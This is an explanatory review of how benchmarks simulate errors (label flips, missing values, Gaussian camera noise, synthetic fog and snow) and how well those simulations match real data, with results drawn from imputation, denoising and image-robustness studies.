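Classifiers designed to be fair did not reliably withstand the noise, even when the feature that determined it was specified. For one of them, FairRS, some fairness gaps grew by more than 300%. Another, FairEG, lost little AUC, but its AUC started about 24% below CatBoost's.

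One difficulty is that these methods equalise error rates measured against incorrect labels. Suppose two groups each contain 100 positive and 900 negative people, and a tenth of the negatives in one group are mislabelled as positive. A perfect classifier finds all 100 labelled positives in the clean group but only 100 of 190, or 53%, in the other. A method can close this apparent gap only by making the perfect classifier worse. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, proved that parity constraints which ignore differences in label error rates between groups can reduce both accuracy and fairness. They correct for this by building each group's label error rates into the loss and the constraints.

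### Structured errors are injected too

The biased flips are as artificial as the random ones, in that Jackson and colleagues chose who would be affected and how often. They justify the choice of groups with earlier research on age, race, poverty, veteran status, high body mass index and unanswered questions. They combined group and class because earlier work had linked such errors to unfair outcomes. But they chose the 30% rate because they wanted an effect strong enough to measure that would not overwhelm the data.

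For one of their tables, Food Stamps, real errors are available for comparison. The table comes from the American Community Survey, and *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects on Estimates* (Meyer, Mittag and Goerge, 2022) checked an early version of that survey against official records in Illinois and Maryland. The survey missed 33% of the households that received food stamps and wrongly counted 0.7% of the others as recipients.

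The benchmark's rule for this table turns recipients into non-recipients in one racial group, at a rate of 30%. The direction and rate are close to what Meyer and colleagues found, but the real errors occurred in every group. Among low-income recipient households, those with a white householder were 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to be missed, after allowing for other characteristics. Those with a householder aged 50 or over were 13 to 15 points more likely to be missed. The benchmark's 30-point difference between one group and everyone else probably overstates the resulting unfairness, and it leaves out the undercount that affects all groups.

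No single rate is realistic for all surveys, either. Using the same official records, Meyer and colleagues found that two other national surveys missed 49% and 23% of recipient households.

### Gaps that depend on the missing value

The same households show that whether an answer is missing can depend on the true answer. In the American Community Survey sample, 53% of the households with no usable answer about food stamps were recipients, compared with 7% of those that answered. Income and other recorded facts may explain some of this difference, but a benchmark that deletes answers completely at random would have no such difference.

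The survey filled these gaps by copying the answers of similar households nearby. Among the households with missing answers, this wrongly marked 28% of non-recipients as recipients. The filled-in answers made up less than 2% of the sample but 38% of its false positives, so the errors were concentrated in the same group as the gaps.

A small example shows why deleting values at random makes such repairs look more accurate than they are. Nine people earn 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 thousand dollars, and three of the incomes are missing. One method fills each gap with the average of the remaining incomes, and another uses the highest remaining income. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the filled-in and true values, in thousands of dollars.

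| Which three incomes are missing | Fill with the average | Fill with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random (all 84 possible choices) | 29.6 | 45.8 |
| The three highest | 45.7 | 21.6 |

When gaps are random, the remaining incomes are representative of the missing ones, so their average is a sensible guess. If the three highest earners withhold their incomes, the average of the rest is 35, and filling the gaps with it lowers the average for all nine people from 50 to 35. The first method's error rises by half, and the ranking of the methods reverses. Someone who relied on a benchmark with random deletions would therefore choose the worse method for a survey in which high earners withhold their incomes.

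### Eleven ways to delete a value

*One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 42 small numerical tables with 11 deletion rules. The researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of its column, so under random deletion, filling every gap with the column's true average would score about 1. K-NN fills a gap from the most similar rows, while MissForest predicts it from the other columns with decision trees. TabImpute is the researchers' own transformer, trained on about 1.2 million synthetic tables with values deleted at random.

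| What the deletion depends on | TabImpute | MissForest | K-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Values in other columns | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| A randomly generated neural network | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| The missing value itself | 2.18 | 2.58 | 2.54 |
| Whether a reading falls outside a sensor's range | 4.18 | 4.47 | 5.96 |

Errors were two to six times larger when a value's deletion depended on the value itself. K-NN and MissForest both fill gaps by averaging observed values, so their estimates cannot fall outside a column's observed range, where out-of-range readings lie.

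However, the label "missing not at random" is too broad to predict how much damage a rule will do. It covers nine of the 11 rules, including the last three in the table. TabImpute scored between 0.85 and 0.94 on five of the nine, close to its result for random deletions, and between 2.05 and 4.18 on the other four. A benchmark could add a rule from the group of five and appear realistic without becoming much harder.

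TabImpute had the lowest error on eight of the 11 deletion rules, even though it was trained only on random deletions. K-NN had lower error than MissForest under random deletion and higher error when out-of-range readings were deleted, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

The reversal was clearer in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained another copy of TabImpute on tables where the chance of a value being deleted depended on the value itself. This copy had a lower error than the standard version on such gaps (1.72 against 2.18) but a higher error on random gaps (1.14 against 0.82). The two copies have the same design, so the difference comes from the deletions they were trained on. To choose between them, users need to know why values are missing, and with real data they seldom do.

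### Real gaps and the choice of score

Values can go missing in groups even when the cause is unrelated to the data. If a laboratory loses a blood sample, every measurement from it is missing. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually delete each cell independently with the same probability, which is unlikely to match real gaps of this kind.

RMSE can also be misleading. In *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*, Grzesiak, Muller and colleagues (2025) simulated 5,000 pairs of related values and deleted about half of one column at random. Filling each gap with its predicted value gave an RMSE of 0.60, and adding realistic scatter to the predictions raised it to 0.84. But when they used the completed data to estimate a slope whose true value was 1, the predictions alone gave about 1.5, while those with added scatter gave about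 1.01. Because RMSE measures only how close each filled value is to the true one, a method can score well even if the completed column varies too little. The scores from Feitelberg and colleagues have the same limitation.

Grzesiak and colleagues compared 73 methods for filling in missing values on how well they reproduced the whole distribution of the data, and included tables with natural gaps. Methods that predict each column from the others in turn did best, especially those in the mice software package. The true values behind natural gaps are unknown, so the researchers used a score that assumes the observed data can account for the gaps. This score can't reliably identify the best method when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

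The mechanism that creates the gaps may matter less to someone who only wants a good prediction. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) put gaps in 30% of the rows of seven tables, applied 15 methods of handling them, and trained classifiers on the results. Most methods gave classifiers of similar quality under every mechanism, and two methods designed for values missing not at random did no better than the leading general ones. On a table about diabetes, one method guessed almost none of the missing categories correctly, yet its classifier performed about as well as the others. Classifiers can compensate for poor guesses by relying on other columns.

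Deleting incomplete rows was the main exception. On the same table, which has only 952 people, deletion lowered the F1 score by up to 0.1 when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

Fairness again behaved differently from predictive performance. When values were missing in the same way in the training and test data, the fairness gap between groups stayed close to its level on clean data for most methods. When Arif Khan and colleagues changed the mechanism or rate of missingness between training and testing on the diabetes table, the fairness gap changed with no consistent pattern. With MissForest, the F1 score stayed roughly steady through these changes, but fairness did not.

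## Camera sensor noise: denoising tests with added Gaussian noise and with real photographs

In a digital photograph, the size of an error depends on the value it affects, because a sensor's bright pixels vary more than its dark ones. Most tests of denoising methods have ignored this. The designer takes a clean photograph, adds an independent draw from a bell curve to every pixel, and scores how closely each method recovers the original. The bell curve has the same standard deviation, σ, everywhere in the picture. (Gaussian noise is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, a test of image classifiers.)

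In 2017, a denoiser from 2007 did better on real photographs than several newer ones that had beaten it on Gaussian noise. Networks trained on more realistic noise have since overtaken it.

### Where the noise comes from

Photons arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects 100 of them on average during an exposure, the count varies with a standard deviation of 10, or 10%. If it collects 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, or 1%. The variance of this "shot noise" equals the average count, so it grows with brightness even though bright areas look cleaner. The circuits that read the sensor add "read noise", which is roughly Gaussian and does not depend on the light. Together they give the Poisson–Gaussian model,

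variance = a·y + b,

where y is the true brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for the sensor's maximum. The shot noise determines a and the read noise determines b. Both depend mainly on the camera and its ISO setting, which controls how strongly it amplifies the signal.

*A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* (Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown) gives a = 0.00298 and b = 0.00004 for a photograph from an LG G4 phone at ISO 800. It also estimates a single σ for the same photograph under a constant-variance model. The table compares the two models on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

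| Pixel | Standard deviation in the sensor data | After gamma correction | Constant-variance model of the sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark (5% of maximum) | 3.5 | about 8 | 5.1 |
| Bright (80% of maximum) | 12.6 | about 6 | 5.1 |

In the sensor data, the bright pixel has about 13 times the variance of the dark one. After gamma correction, which lightens the shadows before the camera saves the picture, the dark pixel has the higher variance. The third column assumes the common curve y^(1/2.2) and no other processing. The constant-variance model is wrong for both pixels before and after gamma correction.

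Other errors stay in the same place from one photograph to the next. "Hot" pixels, for example, always read too high. In the five phones that Abdelhamed and colleagues used, between 0.05% and 1.86% of pixels were defective. Averaging many photographs does not remove these errors, just as it did not remove the shared bias in Michelson's readings. Sensors can also record a faint, uneven pattern in complete darkness, which *Learnability Enhancement for Low-light Raw Denoising* (2022) subtracts before denoising.

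The camera's processing then makes the errors of neighbouring pixels correlated. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the camera estimates the other two from nearby pixels, a step called demosaicing. In the simplest version, a missing green value is the average of the four adjacent green readings. If the errors in those readings are independent and equal in size, the error in the average has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. JPEG compression, which processes pixels in blocks, spreads errors further. The resulting noise forms small blotches, which a denoiser designed for independent errors can treat as detail.

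### The Darmstadt photographs

To score a denoiser on real noise, researchers need a clean version of the same scene. For *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) took pairs of pictures from a tripod. They took the noisy picture at a high ISO with a short exposure, and the reference at the camera's lowest ISO with a proportionally longer exposure. For example, a reference at ISO 100 collects 16 times as much light as a noisy picture at ISO 1600, which cuts the shot noise to a quarter relative to the signal.

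The two pictures never matched perfectly. Plötz and Roth masked objects that had moved, realigned the pictures, corrected for inexact exposure settings and filtered out gradual changes in the lighting. They measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 20·log₁₀(255/RMSE),

in decibels (dB), where a gain of 6 dB halves the error. In a simulation, the corrections raised the reference's PSNR from 43.1 to 53.7 dB. The best denoisers reached about 47 dB on the real photographs, so an uncorrected reference could have been less accurate than the pictures it was supposed to judge.

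The resulting Darmstadt Noise Dataset contains 50 scenes from four cameras, one of them in a phone. Plötz and Roth used it to compare eight denoisers, six of which appear in the table. BM3D, the method from 2007, finds similar small patches within a picture and filters them together. WNNM, NCSR and KSVD also rely on hand-designed models of image patches. TNRD and MLP learned from pictures with added Gaussian noise.

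| Denoiser | Sensor data | Sensor data with variance equalised | Processed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 46.63 dB | 47.14 dB | 34.61 dB |
| WNNM | 46.29 dB | 47.10 dB | 34.44 dB |
| KSVD | 45.53 dB | 46.86 dB | 36.55 dB |
| NCSR | 42.86 dB | 47.06 dB | 33.81 dB |
| TNRD | 44.98 dB | 45.69 dB | 29.92 dB |
| MLP | 42.70 dB | 45.70 dB | 34.14 dB |

BM3D did best on the sensor data, although WNNM, NCSR and TNRD had beaten it in earlier tests with Gaussian noise. For the middle column, Plötz and Roth first transformed the data so that the noise had about the same variance at every brightness. This almost eliminated BM3D's lead over WNNM and NCSR, so most of the gap came from those two methods assuming constant variance. The two trained methods still trailed BM3D by more than 1.4 dB.

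The real noise was weaker than the noise in most published tests, as well as different in pattern. It corresponded to an average σ of about 2.7 in the sensor data, while most published tests used 10 or more, a habit that Plötz and Roth call "mostly a historical artefact". MLP was at a disadvantage because they had versions of it only for σ of 10, 25 and 35. TNRD did not have this problem, because they had trained it at ten noise levels that covered a reasonable range of the real ones.

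On processed pictures, KSVD, which is a year older than BM3D, scored highest, by almost 2 dB. TNRD scored slightly below the untouched noisy pictures, which had a PSNR of 29.98 dB. The benchmark's website later listed a TNRD score of 33.65 dB, according to *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2018). BM3D scored 37.86 dB when Plötz and Roth applied it to the sensor data and processed the result afterwards, over 3 dB more than when they applied it to the processed picture.

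### Averaging 150 phone pictures

Phone sensors are so small that even low-ISO pictures are too noisy to serve as a reference. Abdelhamed and colleagues therefore took 150 pictures of each setup in succession and averaged them, which reduces independent noise by a factor of about 12. Before averaging, they repaired defective pixels and then aligned each picture patch by patch, because optical stabilisation had moved parts of the image by different amounts. On one phone, the shift reached 4.4 pixels over 500 pictures, even on a vibration-damping table.

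The Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD) has about 30,000 noisy pictures of ten indoor scenes, taken with five phones. BM3D again came first on the sensor data, with 45.52 dB. DnCNN, a neural network designed for Gaussian noise, scored 43.30 dB with its published weights. On processed pictures, DnCNN came last of 13 methods with 23.66 dB, while a variant of KSVD came first with 27.51 dB.

Abdelhamed and colleagues then trained DnCNN again on their own pictures, once with real noise and once with Gaussian noise added to the clean references. The version trained on real noise scored higher than the other and clearly beat BM3D, on both lightly and heavily noisy pictures.

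The two copies had the same design and clean pictures, and the Gaussian noise matched the average strength of the real noise. But only the real noise varied in strength from picture to picture, so the gain may come partly from that variation. The training and test patches also came from the same five phones and ten scenes, which probably made the test easier than one using pictures from an unfamiliar camera.

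### Simulating the camera

Collecting matched pictures for every camera takes a lot of work, so researchers have also tried to simulate realistic noise. Guo and colleagues trained one network, CBDNet, on several kinds of simulated noise and tested each version on two sets of processed photographs, the Darmstadt pictures and a smaller collection of JPEGs known as Nam.

| Noise used in training | Darmstadt | Nam |
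|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 32.52 dB | 37.62 dB |
| Variance that grows with brightness | 33.70 dB | 38.40 dB |
| Constant variance, then camera processing | 37.41 dB | 39.03 dB |
| Growing variance, then camera processing | 37.57 dB | 39.20 dB |
| Growing variance, camera processing and JPEG compression | not tested | 40.51 dB |
| *BM3D, for comparison* | 34.51 dB | 39.84 dB |

On the Darmstadt pictures, the network was 2 dB behind BM3D after training on plain Gaussian noise and 3 dB ahead after training on the most realistic version. Simulating the camera's processing gained 4.9 dB, which cuts the error by about 43%, while making the noise variance grow with brightness gained only 1.2 dB. The simulated processing included gamma correction and demosaicing, so correlation between neighbouring pixels may explain only part of the larger gain. On the JPEG photographs, the network outperformed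 BM3D only after its training included compression.

When trained only with better simulated noise, CBDNet scored below TWSC, a hand-designed method for real photographs that reached 37.94 dB on the Darmstadt pictures. After Guo and colleagues added real noisy photographs to the training data, CBDNet reached 38.06 dB, slightly above TWSC.

A more detailed simulator gave learned denoisers a much clearer lead. Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, started with a million internet pictures and reversed the usual steps of camera processing to estimate what the sensor would have recorded. They then added shot and read noise. Their network scored 48.89 dB on the Darmstadt sensor data, against 47.15 dB for BM3D with equalised variance, so its error was about 18% smaller. In 2017, the trained methods were more than 1.4 dB behind BM3D on the same test.

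Brooks and colleagues also trained versions of the network that received no information about the noise level. The one trained on realistic noise scored 48.51 dB and the one trained on Gaussian noise 46.48 dB, so BM3D again fell between them. The Gaussian training noise was stronger on average, which may explain part of the 2 dB difference.

The simulator also matched this benchmark well, because its noise levels and colour settings came from the Darmstadt cameras. Brooks and colleagues applied the network to phone pictures from another collection too, but they show only examples of the results and give no scores.

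### From one camera to another

A denoiser can do well on one set of real photographs and poorly on another. *InDeed* (2025) compares several denoisers on two such sets, SIDD and PolyU. A rival method, MaskedDen, came first on SIDD but did much worse on PolyU. MaskedDen was trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 15, and the paper attributes its success on SIDD to the similar noise level there. If that is right, a method can lead a benchmark of real photographs because its training noise matches the severity of the real noise, even if it doesn't match the pattern.

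Some newer systems train on noise from many cameras. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes a general-purpose denoiser trained on 20% clean pictures, 40% noisy photographs from one phone and 40% pictures with simulated noise from other cameras. Other researchers train a network to generate the noise. *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) tests its generator by training DnCNN on the generated noise and comparing it with a copy trained on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs. The generator was trained on SIDD, so it still needed real pairs from a few phones.

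### Denoising contests in 2025 and 2026

NTIRE, an annual workshop that runs image restoration contests, used real noise from SIDD in its *NTIRE 2019 Challenge on Real Image Denoising* (2019). Its 2025 and 2026 denoising challenges used independent Gaussian noise with σ fixed at 50. For comparison, the average PSNR of the noisy processed pictures corresponds to a σ of about 8 in the Darmstadt dataset and 26 in SIDD.

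The organisers of the NTIRE denoising challenges use Gaussian noise to make results comparable. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The Tenth NTIRE 2025 Image Denoising Challenge Report*, describe it as a widely used benchmark for fair evaluation. Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues (2026), in *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026*, acknowledge that real noise is a complex mixture that includes shot noise and JPEG errors, but argue that a standard noise model lets them attribute higher scores directly to better methods.

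Added noise has the advantage that the organisers know the clean picture exactly, whereas the Darmstadt and SIDD references are estimates. But the contest rules allow extra training pictures, so a higher score may come from more data. The 2025 winner trained on two million extra pictures and finished 1.25 dB ahead of the next team.

In 2026, the top four teams were within 0.03 dB of each other, or about 0.3% in error. Guo and colleagues had earlier improved results on real photographs by over a hundred times that margin by changing only the training noise. A ranking this close on Gaussian noise is a poor guide to which entry would work best in a camera.

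Other recent contests come closer to real conditions. *NTIRE 2025 the 2nd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) in the Wild* (2025) supplied validation pictures with simulated noise based on measurements of a real sensor. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *AIM 2025 Challenge on Real-World RAW Image Denoising* and scored entries on real low-light photographs from several cameras. They wanted denoisers that work across cameras without matched training pictures for each one, so teams had to synthesise their own training noise. The organisers supplied 50 frames taken in darkness for each camera and ISO setting.

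Most teams in that contest built on the same network, NAFNet, and the organisers saw the largest gains from noise synthesis and training strategy. The ranking depended on the quality measure used. One team came sixth for fidelity to the clean reference but second for perceived quality. The outdoor photographs had no clean reference, so the organisers could use only automatic estimates of quality for them.

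## Synthetic blur, fog and snow compared with real weather and real cameras

Unlike a denoiser, which tries to repair a damaged image, a classifier or driving system has to work with the damaged image itself, so researchers test these systems on deliberately damaged images. Besides noise, they add artificial blur, frost, fog and snow, which is much cheaper than collecting and labelling photographs in bad weather. Several groups have compared the results with those on real photographs and videos. The agreement ranges from close to very weak, depending on the condition and how researchers measure it.

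### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to synthetic image corruptions. It applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
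| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severities, so every picture has 75 damaged versions. Some corruptions are harder than others at the same nominal severity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an early neural network. If E(c, s) is a network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

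CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [E_AlexNet(c, 1) + … + E_AlexNet(c, 5)].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

According to the paper, any baseline will do, but the choice can change how networks rank. Suppose network A errs on 20% of brightened pictures and 60% of noisy ones, while network B errs on 30% and 45%. B has the lower average error, at 37.5% against 40%. But if the baseline is AlexNet and it errs on 40% and 90%, A has the better mCE, at 58% against 63%. This is because dividing by AlexNet's errors gives more weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors.

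A low mCE may also reflect accuracy in general. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an mCE of 76.7%, but it also misclassifies only 23.9% of clean pictures, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. To isolate the effect of the damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error before dividing. By this measure ResNet-50 scores 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't fully determine mCE, though. The network DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4%).

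### Robustness beyond accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) also separated robustness from accuracy, on a much larger scale. The study tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including artificial corruptions and several sets of unmodified photographs. Other researchers had built one of these sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original ImageNet collection procedure with new pictures. The 78 classifiers trained without special attention to robustness all did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, and their accuracy on the original predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

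This regularity provides a baseline. Effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the new accuracy one would expect from the trend among ordinary classifiers. If the trend predicts 65% and a classifier reaches 67%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

For the remaining classifiers, most of which had some form of robustness training, the researchers compared effective robustness on artificial corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. When they used adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes designed to fool a network, in place of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted better than the average of all of them,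 but none was consistently predictive.

Few classifiers scored far above the trend on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs, not foggy or blurred ones. The weak correlation is good evidence that resistance to artificial fog is not a general kind of robustness, but it does not show whether that resistance helps in real fog.

### Real blurry photographs

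In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied to an early version of that work with a comparison in which the artificial and real corruptions matched more closely. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. Combining two training methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, gave the lowest error. AugMix blends randomly altered copies of each training picture, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a neural network with randomly disturbed internals.

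The same combination also helped with ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. It cut ResNet-50's error there from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary pictures of the same classes stayed near 8%. In the later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also report that the combination gives a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 percentage points on ImageNet-R. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how far the results generalise.

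The gains from data augmentation did not extend to changes of location. When a network trained on North American shop fronts classified French ones, its error roughly doubled to 56.7%. DeepAugment raised this to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, because blur was the only ImageNet-C corruption for which they had collected a real counterpart.

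### Training on look-alike corruptions

Researchers who use ImageNet-C are supposed to avoid training on its corruptions, but they may train on other distortions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed that these permitted distortions can resemble the test corruptions and greatly improve a network's results on them. They trained a network on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies of the same image. These pictures look motion-blurred, although no motion blur was applied, and the network did much better on motion-blurred test pictures than one trained on clean images. Networks trained on colour changes did not improve.

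To measure the resemblance, the researchers represent each alteration by the average change it causes in a network's internal description of a picture, written f. The distance from a training method to a test corruption c is

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where the minimum is over many sampled training alterations a, and f̄(c) is the average for the corruption. They use the closest sample because networks can learn from rare examples. In one test, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. Across 512 training methods for CIFAR-10 pictures, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

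They then designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that least resembled ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training would have about the same error rate on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 after different kinds of training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
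| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, while AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of common edits. Patch Gaussian beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost to it by 0.9 points on the new corruptions. Its advantage over standard training also shrank, from 8.8 points to 1.1. The new set is probably not just harder, because five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from altered training images showed no consistent increase in error.

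The new corruptions include sparkles, checkerboards and wavy refraction, which are no more realistic than those in ImageNet-C. The experiment shows that a score depends on the overlap between training and test, but it doesn't show which method would work best with a real camera. Rankings on the new set also depend heavily on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be almost level with standard training.

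Mintun and colleagues suggest that overlap could also explain why the two groups reached opposite conclusions about real photographs. If so, methods should carry over to real photographs when the real damage looks like the artificial damage, as with blur, and fail otherwise. They recommend reserving a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers reserve test pictures. ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for tuning, but these include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are too similar to the test corruptions to serve this purpose.

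### A balanced set of corruptions

Seven of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise or blur, so its average rewards methods that handle these two problems. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better selection. They considered 40 corruptions and treated two as overlapping if training on one made a network more robust to the other. This sorted the corruptions into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture.

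The researchers generated thousands of small benchmarks from these categories. For 21 networks, they measured how closely the loss of accuracy on each benchmark correlated with the loss on five sets of natural images. The average correlation was 0.668 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories, and 0.716 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories. For benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the average was 0.740 when every category had equal weight and 0.680 in the most unbalanced selections.

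The largest balanced benchmarks, with three corruptions per category, had an average correlation of 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. This gain is modest, since a single correlation near 0.7 from 21 networks has a standard error of about 0.11. ImageNet-C was the better predictor for ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.857 compared with 0.785.

The correlation of 0.857 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and ImageNetV2, probably because Laugros and colleagues correlated raw losses of accuracy. More accurate networks tend to lose less on both tests, which produces a correlation even if nothing specific to corruption carries over. Taori and colleagues had removed this effect of overall accuracy. This adjustment can matter far more than the choice of corruptions.

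Dropping overlapping corruptions also has a drawback. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, found that models ranked almost identically under lens flare and haze, with a correlation of 0.944. It keeps both because they arise at different stages of taking a picture and need different remedies.

### Street scenes in snow, fog and darkness

Photographs of bad weather allow a more direct comparison. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity 3, and on ACDC, a dataset of photographs of similar scenes in real snow, rain, fog and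 darkness.

The table gives the correlations between the models' scores on the two tests. The last column uses ½ + arcsin(r)/π to convert each correlation r into the share of model pairs that both tests would rank in the same order if the scores were normally distributed. Guessing the order would give 50%.

| Synthetic test | Real photographs | Correlation (r) | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
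| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Synthetic snow predicted the ranking in real snow well, but synthetic fog was a poor predictor of the ranking in real fog. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals, predicted the fog ranking better. A corruption's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate which real condition it can stand for. Brightness is an especially odd substitute for night, because in ImageNet-C it makes pictures lighter.

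Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers need not go out to photograph real conditions. But a correlation of this size can arise without any link between the two kinds of damage. Suppose each model's score on a test is the sum of its general quality and a separate part that reflects how well it copes with that test's particular damage. If general quality varies three times as much as each separate part, measured by variance, the correlation between the tests is

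3/(3 + 1) = 0.75,

even if the separate parts are completely unrelated. A change in training that improves only a model's resistance to artificial fog would then do nothing in real fog, despite a correlation close to the reported 0.759. The general part would be larger still if the study included some very weak models, since these do badly on everything.

The correlations support using synthetic tests to draw up a shortlist from models that differ widely. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between two models with similar scores, whose ranking could easily reverse on real photographs. They also don't show how accurate a model will be in real snow, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even when one is 30 points lower throughout.

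Some synthetic corruptions rank models much as clean images do. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, compares the ranking of 11 models on clean images with their ranking under each corruption, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Under noise, τ was 0.85, so the noise test mostly repeated the clean one. Under snow, it was 0.38, and 17 of the 55 pairs of models switched order. One model rose from seventh to second, and another fell from sixth to last. The snow test therefore adds information, but only footage of real snow could show whether its ranking holds in real snow.

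### Looking real

The synthetic snow that predicted rankings so well in the street-scene study doesn't look much like real snow to people. In separate work on appearance, *CrowdCC* adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the middle 80% of the range for real weather photographs. According to its documentation, this checks only appearance, not whether the rankings carry over to real weather.

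*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a jury of vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to judge whether images convincingly showed snow or rain. The jury accepted 91.7% of real snow photographs and 92.5% of clear-day photographs with snow added by the best AI image editors, so by this standard the artificial snow was as convincing as real snow. The study also found that the edited pictures still differed measurably from real bad-weather photographs, because the underlying scenes had been photographed on clear days. The jury's approval is weak evidence that a driving system would make the same mistakes on edited pictures as on real ones.

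### Fog that thickens with distance

One physical flaw in ImageNet-C's fog is that its density has nothing to do with distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, replaced it with the standard optical model,

I = R·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd),

where R is the clean pixel, A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the fog. If β is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from a pedestrian 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 14% of the light from a car 100 metres away. Fog of this kind hides distant objects first, whereas a pattern unrelated to distance can hide the pedestrian and spare the car.

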